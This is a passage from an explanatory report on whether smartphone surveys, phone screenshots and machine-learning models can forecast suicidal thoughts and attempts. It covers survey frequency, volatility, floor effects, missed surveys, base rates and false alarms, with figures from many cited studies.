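To notice that Ana is in danger on Wednesday but not on Monday, a clinic or company needs to measure her risk often enough to detect the change. Until recently, researchers rarely took such frequent measurements. Franklin's team found in 2017 that less than 1% of research on suicide risk factors tested predictions over a week or less. Smartphone surveys have since shown that suicidal thoughts often change within hours. It is less clear whether the people whose thoughts change most are in the most danger, or whether software can predict the changes.

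### How far ratings move between surveys

*Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies. In the first, 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year received four survey prompts a day for 28 days. In the second, 36 psychiatric inpatients at risk of suicide received four a day during their stay, which averaged ten days. Each survey asked about the person's current desire to die by suicide, intention to do so and ability to resist the urge.

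In the first study, 29% of ratings differed from the next rating, usually four to eight hours later, by at least one standard deviation. In the second, 28% did. The standard deviation is calculated separately for each person, so a change counts as large if it is large for that person.

If each person's ratings were independent draws from a bell curve, about 48% of successive pairs would differ by that much, compared with the 29% observed. The comparison is rough because real ratings bunch at the low end, but it suggests that suicidal thinking changes a lot within hours and also carries over from one survey to the next. Almost everyone in both studies had at least one jump of this size, but a long series of ratings is very likely to include one.

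Change can also be measured by splitting the variation in ratings into differences between people and changes within each person. Changes within people made up 47% of the variation in the first study and 33% among the inpatients. Porras-Segovia, Pérez-Balaguer and colleagues' *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* (2026) followed 99 high-risk outpatients in Madrid for six months and found a figure of 83%. The study's app rotated its questions to avoid boring people, so some of that 83% may be differences between questions. The Madrid group's average level of suicidal thoughts did not change over the six months, even though individual patients' ratings went up and down throughout.

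In the studies by Kleiman and colleagues, hopelessness, loneliness and feeling like a burden changed about as quickly as suicidal thoughts and were higher when those thoughts were stronger. But none of them predicted the next rating of suicidal thoughts once the researchers had accounted for the current one. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies that used ecological momentary assessment and found that few had identified any predictor beyond earlier suicidal thoughts, though some linked later thoughts to low mood, hopelessness or poor sleep. A feeling that arrives at the same time as suicidal thoughts can help a clinician detect them, but it gives no advance warning.

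### How long an episode lasts

Surveys several hours apart cannot show what happens in between, so Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed people more often in *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*. They followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, sending five ordinary surveys a day and, on some days, bursts of six short surveys ten minutes apart. Participants rated both their desire and their intent to kill themselves from 0 to 10, and completed 20,255 surveys in all.

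The researchers classed ratings of 8 to 10 as severe. Their estimates of how long people stayed in that range depended heavily on which surveys they used.

| Surveys used | Severe desire lasts | Severe intent lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Widely spaced only | 9.5 hours | 9.4 hours |
| Closely spaced only | 1.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| All | 3.0 hours | 3.0 hours |

Someone who answers 8 at noon and 8 again at five may have felt much better at two. Widely spaced surveys miss that dip, so two short episodes look like one long one. Closely spaced surveys can make an episode look shorter than it is. A person who answers 8 and then 7 ten minutes later is counted as having left the severe range, though perhaps very little has changed. The statistical model was meant to allow for uneven gaps between surveys, so it should have produced similar estimates from both sets, but it did not. Coppersmith and colleagues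 acknowledge that the model is probably wrong in some respects, so "a few hours" is a safer summary than any single figure in the table.

A person's current desire helped to predict their later desire for about 20 hours, while current intent predicted later intent for only two or three. Desire tended to rise before intent did, with the strongest link at a gap of two to three hours. If Ana followed this average pattern and reported strong desire early on Wednesday evening, someone would have a couple of hours to reach her before her intent peaked. However, people varied widely, and the study did not measure suicidal behaviour, so it does not show whether attempts follow the same timing.

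### How often to ask

These durations allow a rough estimate of how often surveys would catch an episode. If surveys arrive every four hours and an episode is equally likely to begin at any time between them, the chance that a survey falls within the episode is the episode's length divided by four hours. That is 75% for a three-hour episode and 35% for one of 1.4 hours. If people answer 62% of surveys, as the inpatients did, the chances fall to about 47% and 22%. Even these figures assume that people answer as often in a crisis as at other times.

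More frequent surveys detect high suicidal intent in more people. In the timescale study, 31 people rated their intent at 8 or above at least once, and six of them did so only during a burst of closely spaced surveys. But the bursts also doubled the number of surveys, so part of the gain came from the additional surveys rather than their close spacing.

A few surveys a day are enough for a clinic to identify which patients have the most severe suicidal thoughts. People's average ratings from the ordinary surveys and from the bursts were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 for desire and 0.97 for intent. Identifying which evening is dangerous requires much more frequent surveys, and few people would put up with one every ten minutes for long.

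Concentrating surveys at the riskiest time of day would help if such a time exists. Kleiman's team found no steady rise or fall over the day. In Kim, Kwon and colleagues' *Feasibility and adherence to ecological momentary assessment among community-dwelling adults* (2025), 20 adults attending a South Korean suicide-prevention centre wore a wrist device and pressed a button when they had a strong suicidal impulse. They pressed it most often between 9 and 10 p.m. This was one small group, but the Pennsylvania team described earlier sent its last surveys by 9 p.m. and would have missed that hour. Pressing a button also takes less effort than answering a questionnaire, but someone in distress still has to do it.

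### Whether volatility marks the people in most danger

Researchers usually measure volatility by squaring the differences between successive ratings, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A person who answers 0, 4, 0, 4 has a volatility of 4, while one who answers 0, 0, 4, 4 has a volatility of about 2.3, even though both sets of ratings have the same average and spread.

In Kleiman's first study, people with more severe thoughts on average also had more volatile thoughts (a correlation of 0.49), and Kivelä and colleagues report the same pattern across studies. The rating scale itself produces part of this pattern. If the lowest possible rating is 0, someone whose average is 0 cannot vary at all, and someone whose average is slightly higher can vary only a little. High volatility may therefore just identify people with more severe thoughts. Volatility is worth measuring separately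 only if it predicts attempts better than the average rating does.

*A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking* (Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2021) compared models that used different information from a hospital stay to predict suicide attempts after discharge. The researchers surveyed 83 psychiatric inpatients in Boston four to six times a day, then asked them two and four weeks after discharge whether they had attempted suicide; nine had.

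| Information in the model | AUC | AUC with missed surveys added |
|---|---|---|
| Data from admission | 0.71 | Not reported |
| Average of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Changes in the ratings | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The study is much better evidence for asking patients repeatedly than for any particular way of summarising their answers. The middle column favours volatility, and rapid changes were the strongest predictors of an attempt, but the AUC compares only nine patients who made an attempt with 74 who did not. Moving one of the nine from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by 0.11, which is more than the gap between 0.81 and 0.89. The advantage of volatility also disappeared once Wang and colleagues added the percentage of surveys each patient had missed.

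*Highly variable suicidal ideation* (2020) followed 51 people with depression for two years, surveying them for a week at a time on six occasions. The volatility of their suicidal thoughts did not change over that time. People with more volatile thoughts also had larger increases in suicidal thoughts after stressful events, as fluid vulnerability theory predicts. If volatility is a lasting trait, it may help a clinic decide which patients to follow, but not when to contact them.

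Another approach is to group people by several features of their thoughts at once. In *Digital Phenotypes of Real-Time Suicidal Ideation*, Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2024) surveyed 82 people with active suicidal thoughts four times a day for 21 days, and looked for links with suicide attempts over the following year. They found three groups that differed in how frequent, intense and volatile their thoughts were. One group had frequent, intense thoughts that were only moderately volatile, so severity and volatility do not always go together. Because the groups differed in all three features, comparing their suicide attempts cannot isolate the effect of volatility.

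In some groups, severity alone may be enough to predict risk. Portillo-van Diest, Vilagut and colleagues (2025), in *Subtypes of suicidal ideation among university students*, conclude that the severity of students' daily suicidal thoughts predicted later active thoughts and attempts. Volatility remains a plausible warning sign, and the outpatients described earlier who made a second attempt also had more variable thoughts. But these studies do not establish that measuring volatility improves prediction much once a clinic knows how severe a person's thoughts usually are. Clinics should not assume that severe thoughts are less dangerous because they are steady.

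### A model that uses screenshots

The group that took a screenshot every five seconds while people used their phones has since tried to predict suicidal thoughts from the images. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 70 adults with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past month, who received six surveys a day for 28 days.

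For each completed survey, the researchers collected the screenshots from the previous two hours, about 2.5 million in all. They labelled each one according to whether the person then reported any suicidal thoughts, and trained vision-language models, which process images and text together, to predict the label. Averaging the scores of all the screenshots before a survey gave a prediction for that survey. The team tested its best model in two ways:

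- **Later days of known people.** The model learned from the first 70% of each person's surveys and predicted the last 30%. Its AUC was 0.83.
- **New people.** The model learned from half of the participants and predicted the surveys of the other half. Its AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

The AUC of 0.83 does not measure how well the model followed people's changing thoughts, as an invented example shows. Suppose Ana reports suicidal thoughts in one of ten surveys and Ben in nine of ten. A model gives all of Ana's surveys a score of 0.1 and all of Ben's a score of 0.9. Matching each of the ten surveys with suicidal thoughts to each of the ten without makes 100 pairs. The model ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties that count as half, so the AUC is 0.90. But each person's score never changes, so it can't show when Ana or Ben is having suicidal thoughts.

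Jacobucci and colleagues checked for this effect by replacing each prediction with the average prediction for that person, which removes all information about timing. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.86. The model would therefore have seemed at least as accurate if it had learned only which people tended to report suicidal thoughts.

The model did learn something about timing. When the researchers calculated a separate AUC for each person, the median was 0.70. Given two surveys from the same person, one with suicidal thoughts and one without, the model would typically rank them correctly seven times in ten. This result is modest, and it comes from only 39 of the 64 people in the test. The other 25 had no changes to predict, because 19 reported no suicidal thoughts in the test period and six reported them every time. Half of the 64 had 13 or fewer surveys in the test, which makes the individual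 figures imprecise.

Some of the signal may also have come from the study itself. The screenshots with the highest scores included conversations about crises, safety messages from social platforms and screens that resembled questionnaires. Participants who reported active suicidal thoughts in a survey saw a pop-up with crisis resources. If the next survey came within two hours, that pop-up could be among the screenshots used to predict its answers. The model may therefore sometimes have detected a person's previous answer, which a clinic would already have. Time of day and amount of phone use do not explain the result, since a model given only those had an AUC of 0.52.

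The scores were also poor estimates of probability. They were far too close to the middle of the range, and a standard correction helped little. A service could use them to rank surveys by risk, but not to set a threshold with the net benefit formula.

### Why the model failed on new people

Jacobucci and colleagues think the signs of risk on a phone differ from person to person. A late-night conversation may be a bad sign for someone who usually sleeps at that hour but mean nothing for someone who works nights. Kim, Kim and colleagues' *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* (2026), a review of 14 studies of phone and wearable data, similarly notes that seeing fewer people can accompany a crisis in one person and be routine for another.

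Another possible explanation is that the model had too few people to learn from in the second test, only about 35, to find patterns that most people share. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell the two explanations apart. They also tried models that had not been trained on the study's participants, including one that other researchers had trained on mental health posts from Reddit. None had an AUC above 0.60, but these were fairly small open models, so a more capable one might do better.

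A much simpler method did slightly better on new people, with an AUC of 0.62. The team searched the screenshots for 276 crisis-related terms, such as words about hopelessness or sleep, and used the text of the screenshots with the most matches. Jacobucci and colleagues suggest starting each patient with this kind of word search and switching to a personal model after a calibration period.

In the study, calibration took 70% of a 28-day schedule, or about 20 days. Those days are among the most dangerous for a patient who has just left psychiatric hospital. A chatbot company would have the same difficulty with a user who opens an account during a crisis.

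### Predicting tomorrow from recent answers

A model can avoid this delay if it uses what people say about themselves. Kentopp, Francisco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth*, used daily surveys from 78 adolescents in the four weeks after they left psychiatric hospital, and had enough data to analyse 77. The models predicted whether each adolescent would report passive suicidal ideation the next day, meaning a wish to be dead without thoughts of killing oneself. (Czyz is a co-author, and the group and schedule match those of her study described earlier. The two studies probably share data, so they should not count as independent successes.)

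The researchers always tested the models on an adolescent whose data they had left out of the training, and the best models still had an AUC of 0.90. This does not contradict the screenshot study, because the models received the new adolescent's own answers from the days before. Unlike an hour on Instagram, a report of frequent suicidal thoughts means roughly the same thing for everyone.

Kentopp and colleagues also tested a very simple rule, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today. It had an AUC of 0.83. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the fact that suicidal thoughts on one day are often followed by suicidal thoughts on the next. The strongest predictors were the average duration and frequency of passive thoughts over the previous week. (The duration figures are shaky, because the researchers had to estimate 82% of them from frequency.)

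At one cut-off, a model without any hospital data had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 87%. The adolescents reported passive suicidal thoughts on about a third of days. Over 100 days, the model would correctly flag about 26 of the 33 days with passive thoughts, miss seven, and wrongly flag nine others. This performance is far better than that of any forecast of suicide attempts described so far, largely because passive thoughts are common in this group.

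Forecasts are likely to be weakest when a crisis follows a calm period. The rule that tomorrow will be like today misses every such crisis, and the overall AUC doesn't measure how often the better models catch them. If Ana had reported no suicidal thoughts for a week, a model that relied mainly on weekly averages would probably give her a low risk score on Tuesday night, unless her lost sleep had already affected her mood ratings.

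Nine pieces of information collected in hospital, including depression, hopelessness and repeated past attempts, did not improve the predictions, even in the first days after discharge. This supports following patients over time rather than relying on a single assessment. But all the adolescents had been in hospital because of a recent attempt or serious suicidal thoughts, so they were already alike in many of these respects. The same information might be more useful in a more mixed group.

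Other studies have had similar or weaker results. Melia, Musacchio Schafer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 studies in *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* and reported average AUCs of 0.74 to 0.86 for predicting suicidal thoughts. In the review of phone and wearable data, the six studies that made predictions had AUCs from 0.56 to 0.89. The highest came from a single study of heart rate variability, the small differences in time between heartbeats. Measures of sleep and movement had few significant links with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which is disappointing because devices can collect them without effort from the patient.

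### Ratings at the bottom of the scale

A floor effect occurs when most answers are at the lowest point of a scale. In the timescale study, 0 was the most common rating of desire for 56% of participants and of intent for 74%. Fifteen of the 105 participants never rated their intent above 0. All of them had recently had suicidal thoughts, so the floor effect would be much greater among chatbot users in general.

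Floor effects limit what a model can learn. In the screenshot study, 63% to 69% of answers had the lowest possible score, and only 10% to 15% suggested at least moderate suicidal thoughts. Jacobucci and colleagues therefore reduced the 2-to-10 scale to two categories, 2 and anything higher. A person who moved from 2 to 3 counted as having suicidal thoughts, but a move from 3 to 10, which a clinician would most want to know about, did not count as a change.

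A low answer can also be ambiguous. The lowest rating on Kleiman's scale meant that desire or intention was "not strong", which covers both faint suicidal thoughts and none. Asking repeatedly helps a little, since Kivelä and colleagues found that more people report suicidal thoughts in momentary surveys than in conventional questionnaires.

### What missed surveys mean

Every study of this kind has gaps, and they are much larger when monitoring lasts for months.

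| Study | People | Length | Surveys answered | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiman and colleagues, recent attempt | 54 | 28 days | 63% | Up to $50 |
| Kleiman and colleagues, inpatients | 36 | Hospital stay | 62% | $10 a day |
| Jacobucci and colleagues | 70 | 28 days | 69% | Up to $230 |
| Kentopp and colleagues | 77 | 28 days | 74% | $222 |
| Porras-Segovia and colleagues | 99 | 6 months | 29% | None |

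The Madrid patients answered least often, even though they had the lightest schedule, with one prompt a day and at most four questions. This is likely because the study was long and the patients weren't paid, though the groups also differed in other ways. *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* followed 14 patients for about 11 months and reports survey use of 56% at one site and 34% at the other. Figures in a health service would likely be closer to these than to the roughly 70% typical of short studies.

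Gaps in survey data do the most harm if people stop answering when they are getting worse. Two small studies suggest this may happen. Missed surveys helped predict suicide attempts among the Boston inpatients. Among the 20 adults in South Korea, those who felt more stressed at the start answered fewer surveys (a correlation of −0.59). The group's response rate also fell from 87% in the first two weeks to 76% in the next two.

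The screenshot study suggests otherwise. Phones kept taking screenshots when participants ignored a survey, so the researchers could compare the model's scores before completed and missed surveys. The scores were almost the same. But this check relies on a model that was only moderately good at following changes within a person. It also leaves out times when the phone was off or untouched, which might include some of the worst nights.

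Both findings could be true. People who miss many surveys may be at higher risk overall, even if any particular missed survey means little. In that case, a clinic should pay attention when a patient who usually answers stops responding for several days. But an alarm after every missed survey would be useless, because someone who gets four prompts a day and answers 62% of them misses more than ten a week.

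### From predicting thoughts to predicting attempts

The screenshot and next-day models both predict suicidal thoughts rather than behaviour. Two participants in the screenshot study went to hospital in a suicidal crisis during the 28 days, but none reported a suicide attempt, so the study cannot show whether the model's scores rise before one. Kentopp and colleagues write that predicting behaviour remains "elusive".

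A model that predicts suicidal thoughts could still be good enough to trigger a message about coping skills, but it would be a poor guide to when someone should visit a patient. Ben reports suicidal thoughts nearly every day, so a model can predict them correctly nearly every day without helping anyone tell which day he might act on them.

Kentopp and colleagues point out that some people who attempt suicide report never having had active thoughts of killing themselves. A system that relies on detecting such thoughts would miss these people, however frequent its checks.

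The Boston study did predict suicide attempts, but its surveys ended when patients left hospital. It used their ratings on the ward to estimate who would attempt suicide at some point in the next month. Even if those estimates had been perfect, the hospital would have known which patients to call but not when to call them.

### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would track people over time, including on the days when some of them attempt suicide, and record the time of each attempt. Researchers could then compare a model's scores in the hours before an attempt with its scores for the same person at the same time on other days. Unlike the interviews with adolescents described earlier, this comparison would not rely on memory.

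Such a study would have to be large. About 11% of the Boston patients attempted suicide in the month after discharge. At that rate, researchers would need more than 900 patients to observe attempts by 100. *Deep phenotyping of suicidal ideation after discharge from psychiatric inpatient care* describes a study that will recruit 200 inpatients and follow them for four weeks after discharge, using phone surveys, video diaries and phone sensor data. It should improve knowledge of suicidal thoughts in this period, but at the Boston rate only about 22 patients would attempt suicide. The number may be lower because the study also accepts people whose suicidal thoughts are in the past.

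The researchers should test any model on patients and hospitals whose data were not used to train it, and compare it with three simple baselines: a score from health records, the patient's average rating so far, and their most recent answer. They should report accuracy both within each person and across the group, and count attempts that happen after a patient stops responding. They would also have to act on answers that suggest danger, which could prevent some of the attempts the model had correctly predicted. Recording every call and visit would at least show where that might have happened.

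If a person's scores were no higher before an attempt than at other times, close monitoring might still help clinics choose whom to support, but it could not help them decide when to provide that support. If scores rose clearly before an attempt, even in new patients, clinics would have a reason to change a person's care from day to day. They would still need to know how many false alarms came with each correct warning.

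## Whether rarity or changing risk limits prediction

The number of false alarms for each correct warning depends on how informative the warning is and how often the outcome happens in the period the warning covers. Teismann and colleagues think the rarity of suicide is the main reason nobody can predict it, and treat rapid changes in suicidal thinking as a further complication. Psychologists who favour repeated measurement put more weight on these changes. The arithmetic supports Teismann and colleagues on false alarms, but changing risk better explains why one-time assessments miss so many dangerous days.

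### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a flag:

odds after a flag = odds before it × positive likelihood ratio

About 2% of people die by suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, so the odds are 2 to 98. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the best pooled result for existing algorithms, raises them to 20 to 98. The positive predictive value is then 20 in 118, or 17%. Spittal and colleagues did this calculation for several groups, including these three:

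| Outcome and group | Yearly base rate | Odds before | Odds after a flag | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 2 to 98 | 20 to 98 | 17% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 16 to 84 | 160 to 84 | 66% |

The same flag is right far more often in a high-risk group. The difference is partly because the last row counts self-harm rather than death, but the pattern holds for self-harm alone. In the general population, where 1.5% of people harm themselves in a year, the flag would be right 13% of the time.

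When an outcome is rare enough, even a very accurate test is wrong about most of the people it flags. Teismann and colleagues quote Craig Bryan's example of a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group where 20% of people die by suicide, 96% of its flags would be correct. In the US population, where the suicide rate is 13 per 100,000, only 1.3% would be correct.

The rule can also be used in reverse to calculate how informative a flag would have to be. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) do this in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*. At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to be right 10% of the time, 33 to be right 25% of the time, and 99 to be right 50% of the time. They point out that ratios this large are rare anywhere in epidemiology.

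Spittal and colleagues would consider a flag clinically useful only if its likelihood ratio were at least 20 when the yearly base rate is 16%, or at least 50 when it is 6.5%. At either threshold, nearly four in five flags would be correct. This standard is sensible for a hospital admission but far too strict for a phone call, as the net benefit formula shows.

When the outcome is common, a much weaker flag is enough for most flags to be correct. The best model in *Predicting short-term suicidal thoughts in adolescents using machine learning*, the Czyz study described at the start, had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%, a likelihood ratio of only 4.5. Yet 74% of its flags were correct, even though it forecast a single day. Those figures imply that the adolescents had suicidal thoughts on roughly four days in ten.

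### From a year to a day

A clinician deciding whether Ana can go home tonight needs a forecast for the next few hours or days. If she belongs to the group with a 16% yearly risk of self-harm and the risk is the same every day, her daily risk is about 0.05%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 would then be correct about 0.5% of the time when predicting self-harm within a day, compared with 66% within a year.

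A daily flag would have an even chance of being right only if it were nearly 2,100 times as likely to appear on a day with an act as on a day without one. If it caught half of all acts, it could wrongly flag each person only about once in eleven years.

Real risk changes over time and is highest soon after a patient leaves hospital. Teismann and colleagues allow for this in a model of suicide among discharged psychiatric patients, using measured death rates and a test with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. For each correct prediction, the test would give about 77 false alarms over a year, 220 over the first month, 660 over the first week, and 4,600 over a single day. The single-day figure is rough because they had no daily death rate and used the rate for the first week.

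Shortening the forecast period from a year to a single day in the first week after discharge raises the number of false alarms per correct prediction about sixtyfold. The increase would be 365-fold if the death rate that week were not six times the average for the year. Clustering of deaths after discharge therefore helps a forecaster who knows the discharge date, but not nearly enough to make up for the shorter period.

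*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in real records. The researchers tested their model on 126,800 discharges from US veterans' hospitals and flagged the 5% with the highest scores.

| Period after discharge | Share of suicides flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
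| 7 days | 41% | 0.19% |
| 30 days | 37% | 0.39% |
| 90 days | 34% | 0.82% |
| 180 days | 45% | 1.6% |

A flag multiplied the odds of suicide by about eight over 7 days and about nine over 180 days, so it was almost as informative over the shorter period. Nearly all of the fall in predictive value came from there being fewer deaths to predict. (Yang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.64 over 180 days, which doesn't fit their other results. The top 20% of scores included 91% of the suicides, which would make the AUC at least 0.73.)

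*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed et al.) found much the same for suicide attempts after mental health visits. The best model ranked visits about equally well over both periods studied, with an AUC of 0.867 over 30 days and 0.858 over 90 days. But among visits with scores in the top 1%, an attempt followed within 30 days 5.5% of the time, about half the 11.1% rate within 90 days.

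Daily flags can pick the right people and still produce figures like these. If a service flags someone every day for a year and that person makes one attempt, one daily flag is correct and 364 are false, although a single flag covering the whole year would have been correct.

False alarms matter most when the response is a heavy burden on the patient. Large and colleagues estimate that a high-risk psychiatric patient has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of suicide in an average week. If a temporary factor raised that risk tenfold, a hospital would still have to supervise almost 500 such patients for a week to prevent one death, even if supervision always worked.

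### If someone knew the worst days

Supporters of repeated measurement could reply that these calculations use flags based on old information. A flag based on the user's current state might be much more informative. Some invented numbers can illustrate the possible gain.

Suppose half of all acts of self-harm fall on the worst 5% of days, and an instrument identifies those days perfectly. It would have a sensitivity of 50% and flag about 5% of days without self-harm, giving a likelihood ratio of only about 10. In the group with a 16% yearly risk, about 0.5% of flags would be followed by self-harm that day. If every act fell on the worst 5% of days, the likelihood ratio would be about 20, and about 1% of flags would be followed by self-harm that day.

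Combining information about people with information about days would help more. Suppose a record-based score picks out people with a ratio of 10, the instrument picks out days with a ratio of 10, and the two are independent. The ratios multiply to 100, and 4.6% of flags would be correct. This is optimistic, because many records in a group like this look alike, so a score based on them would probably be weaker. But a clinic still has good reason to use both kinds of information, and a flag this accurate would easily justify a same-day call.

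So changing risk alone cannot explain why flags are so often wrong. Even if we knew exactly how risk was changing, most flags would still be wrong, unless acts cluster far more tightly than in this example.

### What a weekly check misses

Volatility causes a different problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Dana's risk of a suicide attempt is 10 in 100,000 every day. Eli's is 1 in 100,000 on nine days out of ten and 91 in 100,000 on the tenth. Their average risk is the same, and each has about a 3.6% chance of an attempt within a year, so even a perfectly accurate yearly score would be the same for both.

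Suppose a service measures risk perfectly and acts when the risk exceeds 50 in 100,000. Dana never crosses that threshold, however often the service checks. Eli crosses it on one day in ten, and those days carry 91% of his total risk. If the service checks him once a week, it will catch one in seven of those days. It will therefore act on days that carry only 13% of his risk, even though it measures risk perfectly.

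A weekly check does better if bad days come in runs. If a run lasts three days, the check has a three in seven chance of falling within it, and a clinician who called then might help with the rest of the run. The check does much worse if the danger lasts only an hour or two. Coppersmith and colleagues found that when intent to kill themselves rose among participants who rarely reported any, it stayed elevated for a median of about 50 minutes. A weekly question about how someone feels right now has about a 1 in 200 chance of falling within a particular 50-minute episode.

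In principle, a daily check would solve this problem by catching all of Eli's bad days. But his chance of an attempt on each of those days is still only about 1 in 1,100, so nearly every alert would be a false alarm. Measuring more often catches the cases that a static safeguard misses when risk changes, but any safeguard will still raise false alarms because attempts are rare.

Volatility also has an advantage for forecasters. Dana's risk is the same every day, so measuring it can't help a clinic choose which day to call her. Eli's risk is concentrated on a few days, so a clinic that could identify them could call on those days. As risk becomes more variable, a one-time assessment predicts it less well, and continuous assessment could improve the forecast more.

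### Three meanings of "hardest to forecast"

People who say risk is hardest to forecast for the most vulnerable could mean that flags are wrong more often, that each person's outcome is more uncertain, or that it is harder to rank people who share the same risk factors.

Flags are generally wrong less often for the most vulnerable users than for the general public, as long as the outcome and the period stay the same, because a higher base rate makes a flag right more often. In the emergency department study by Nock and colleagues, 46% of the patients flagged by the best six-month model attempted suicide within six months. No flag for the general public is right nearly as often. The exception would be a group for which the flag is much less informative, and Fanshawe and Fazel note that likelihood ratios can vary with the base rate.

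Each person's outcome becomes harder to predict as their risk rises toward 50%. For an outcome that either happens or does not, statisticians measure this uncertainty by the variance p(1 − p), where p is the person's risk. The variance is zero when the outcome is certain and highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. At a yearly risk of 0.01% it is 0.0001, at 2% it is about 0.02, and at 16% it is 0.13. A prediction that nobody will have the outcome would be wrong for one person in 10,000 at a risk of 0.01% and about one in six at 16%.

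A flag can increase this uncertainty. In the group with a 16% risk, flagged people have a 66% risk and a variance of 0.23. The flag helps identify who needs help, even though the outcome for each flagged person is closer to 50/50.

People with similar histories are usually harder to rank by risk. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score for estimating suicide attempt* (Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues, 2021) tested a 23-item checklist on 18,024 US adults, with follow-up of one to three years. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, was 0.92 overall but 0.82 among people with past suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of that group, 4.8% attempted suicide, compared with 0.4% of everyone else.

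The likely reason is that many pairs in the full sample include one person with a history of suicidal thoughts and one without, and the checklist has an item on that history. When everyone has such a history, that item no longer separates them, and the ranking depends on the remaining items. The Massachusetts models that combined clinicians' answers also ranked patients less well in emergency departments, where attempts were twenty times as common as among outpatients.

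An AUC of 0.82 is still much better than guessing, so people who share a history can be ranked by risk. The differences useful for ranking them must lie outside that history. Some may be lasting traits that nobody has measured, and others may be what is happening to each person this week. If these current events matter most, changing risk is part of why ranking is harder among the most vulnerable.

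### Could more data lift the limit?

Large and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about suicide to chance, and they use smoking to explain how chance differs from ignorance. Nobody can know whether a teenage smoker will develop lung cancer decades later, and learning more about the teenager might not help much. But if the same person coughs up blood in middle age, a scan and a biopsy can determine whether cancer is present.

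In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier contest in which researchers used 12,942 survey answers, collected from birth to age nine, to predict children's school grades at 15. The best model explained only 19% of the variation. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. One boy, Charles, was predicted to average 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75, because that term he attended school online from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.

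Lundberg and colleagues divide the error in any forecast into two parts:

- **Irreducible error** is the variation among people who look identical in the data. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the average of p(1 − p) across groups of such people.
- **Learning error** is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people who look identical.

The word "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because this error is fixed only for a given set of information and a given outcome. No survey of Charles at nine could have revealed what happened in the basement, but a question asked that term could have. Similarly, a model using Ana's records from Monday can't predict her quarrel on Wednesday, but someone who talks to her on Wednesday evening can learn about it.

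Adding more people to a dataset reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. A hospital that doubles the number of records in its model, for example, still has no data on how patients slept last night. Adding more facts about each person can reduce irreducible error, but it may increase learning error because the model has more possible patterns to learn from the same number of people.

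Rarity also makes it harder to learn which factors predict risk, as Fanshawe and Fazel point out. Researchers would need more than 14,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a factor that is present in 10% of people and doubles a 1% risk. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a study that examined 2,978 factors with only 222 suicide attempts to learn from, although a common rule of thumb calls for at least ten cases per factor. National databases are large enough to help, but they rarely record how a person's symptoms change from day to day, and the studies that do have usually been small.

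Using more detail from medical records has improved prediction little so far. Shortreed and colleagues gave their models about 1,500 predictors, many describing the timing and frequency of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits. They expected this to help most with near-term forecasts, but for suicide attempts within 30 days of a mental health visit, the AUC rose only from 0.857 to 0.867. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* had a similar result for the 180 days after an emergency visit. Knowing whether a patient had used certain services in the previous six months raised the AUC from 0.76 to between 0.78 and 0.82, depending on the service, but monthly counts and trends added little more. Both results are good evidence against analyzing appointment dates in more detail. Neither study had daily reports of a person's mood, so the results are little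 guide to whether those would help.

Lundberg and colleagues generally expect low accuracy, but they think forecasts over very short periods, such as a day, may be an exception. Weather forecasting gives some support for this, since *As good as it gets* notes that forecasts become virtually impossible beyond about two weeks. But rain is common, while suicide attempts are rare, and rarer still over a shorter period. A forecaster working over a shorter period has fresher information, but that information has to improve faster than the base rate falls for the forecast to be more accurate.

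The best evidence that changing risk might limit prediction is a new study from Nock's laboratory at Harvard. FAS Current's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) describes more than 600 adults and adolescents who had recently received emergency or inpatient psychiatric care. An app offered them six surveys a day for three months, then one a day for three more, and nearly 500 completed at least one full survey. The model identified 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. Agitation was a much stronger sign than depression, and each extra point of agitation on a scale from 0 to 10 was associated with an 11% higher likelihood of an attempt.

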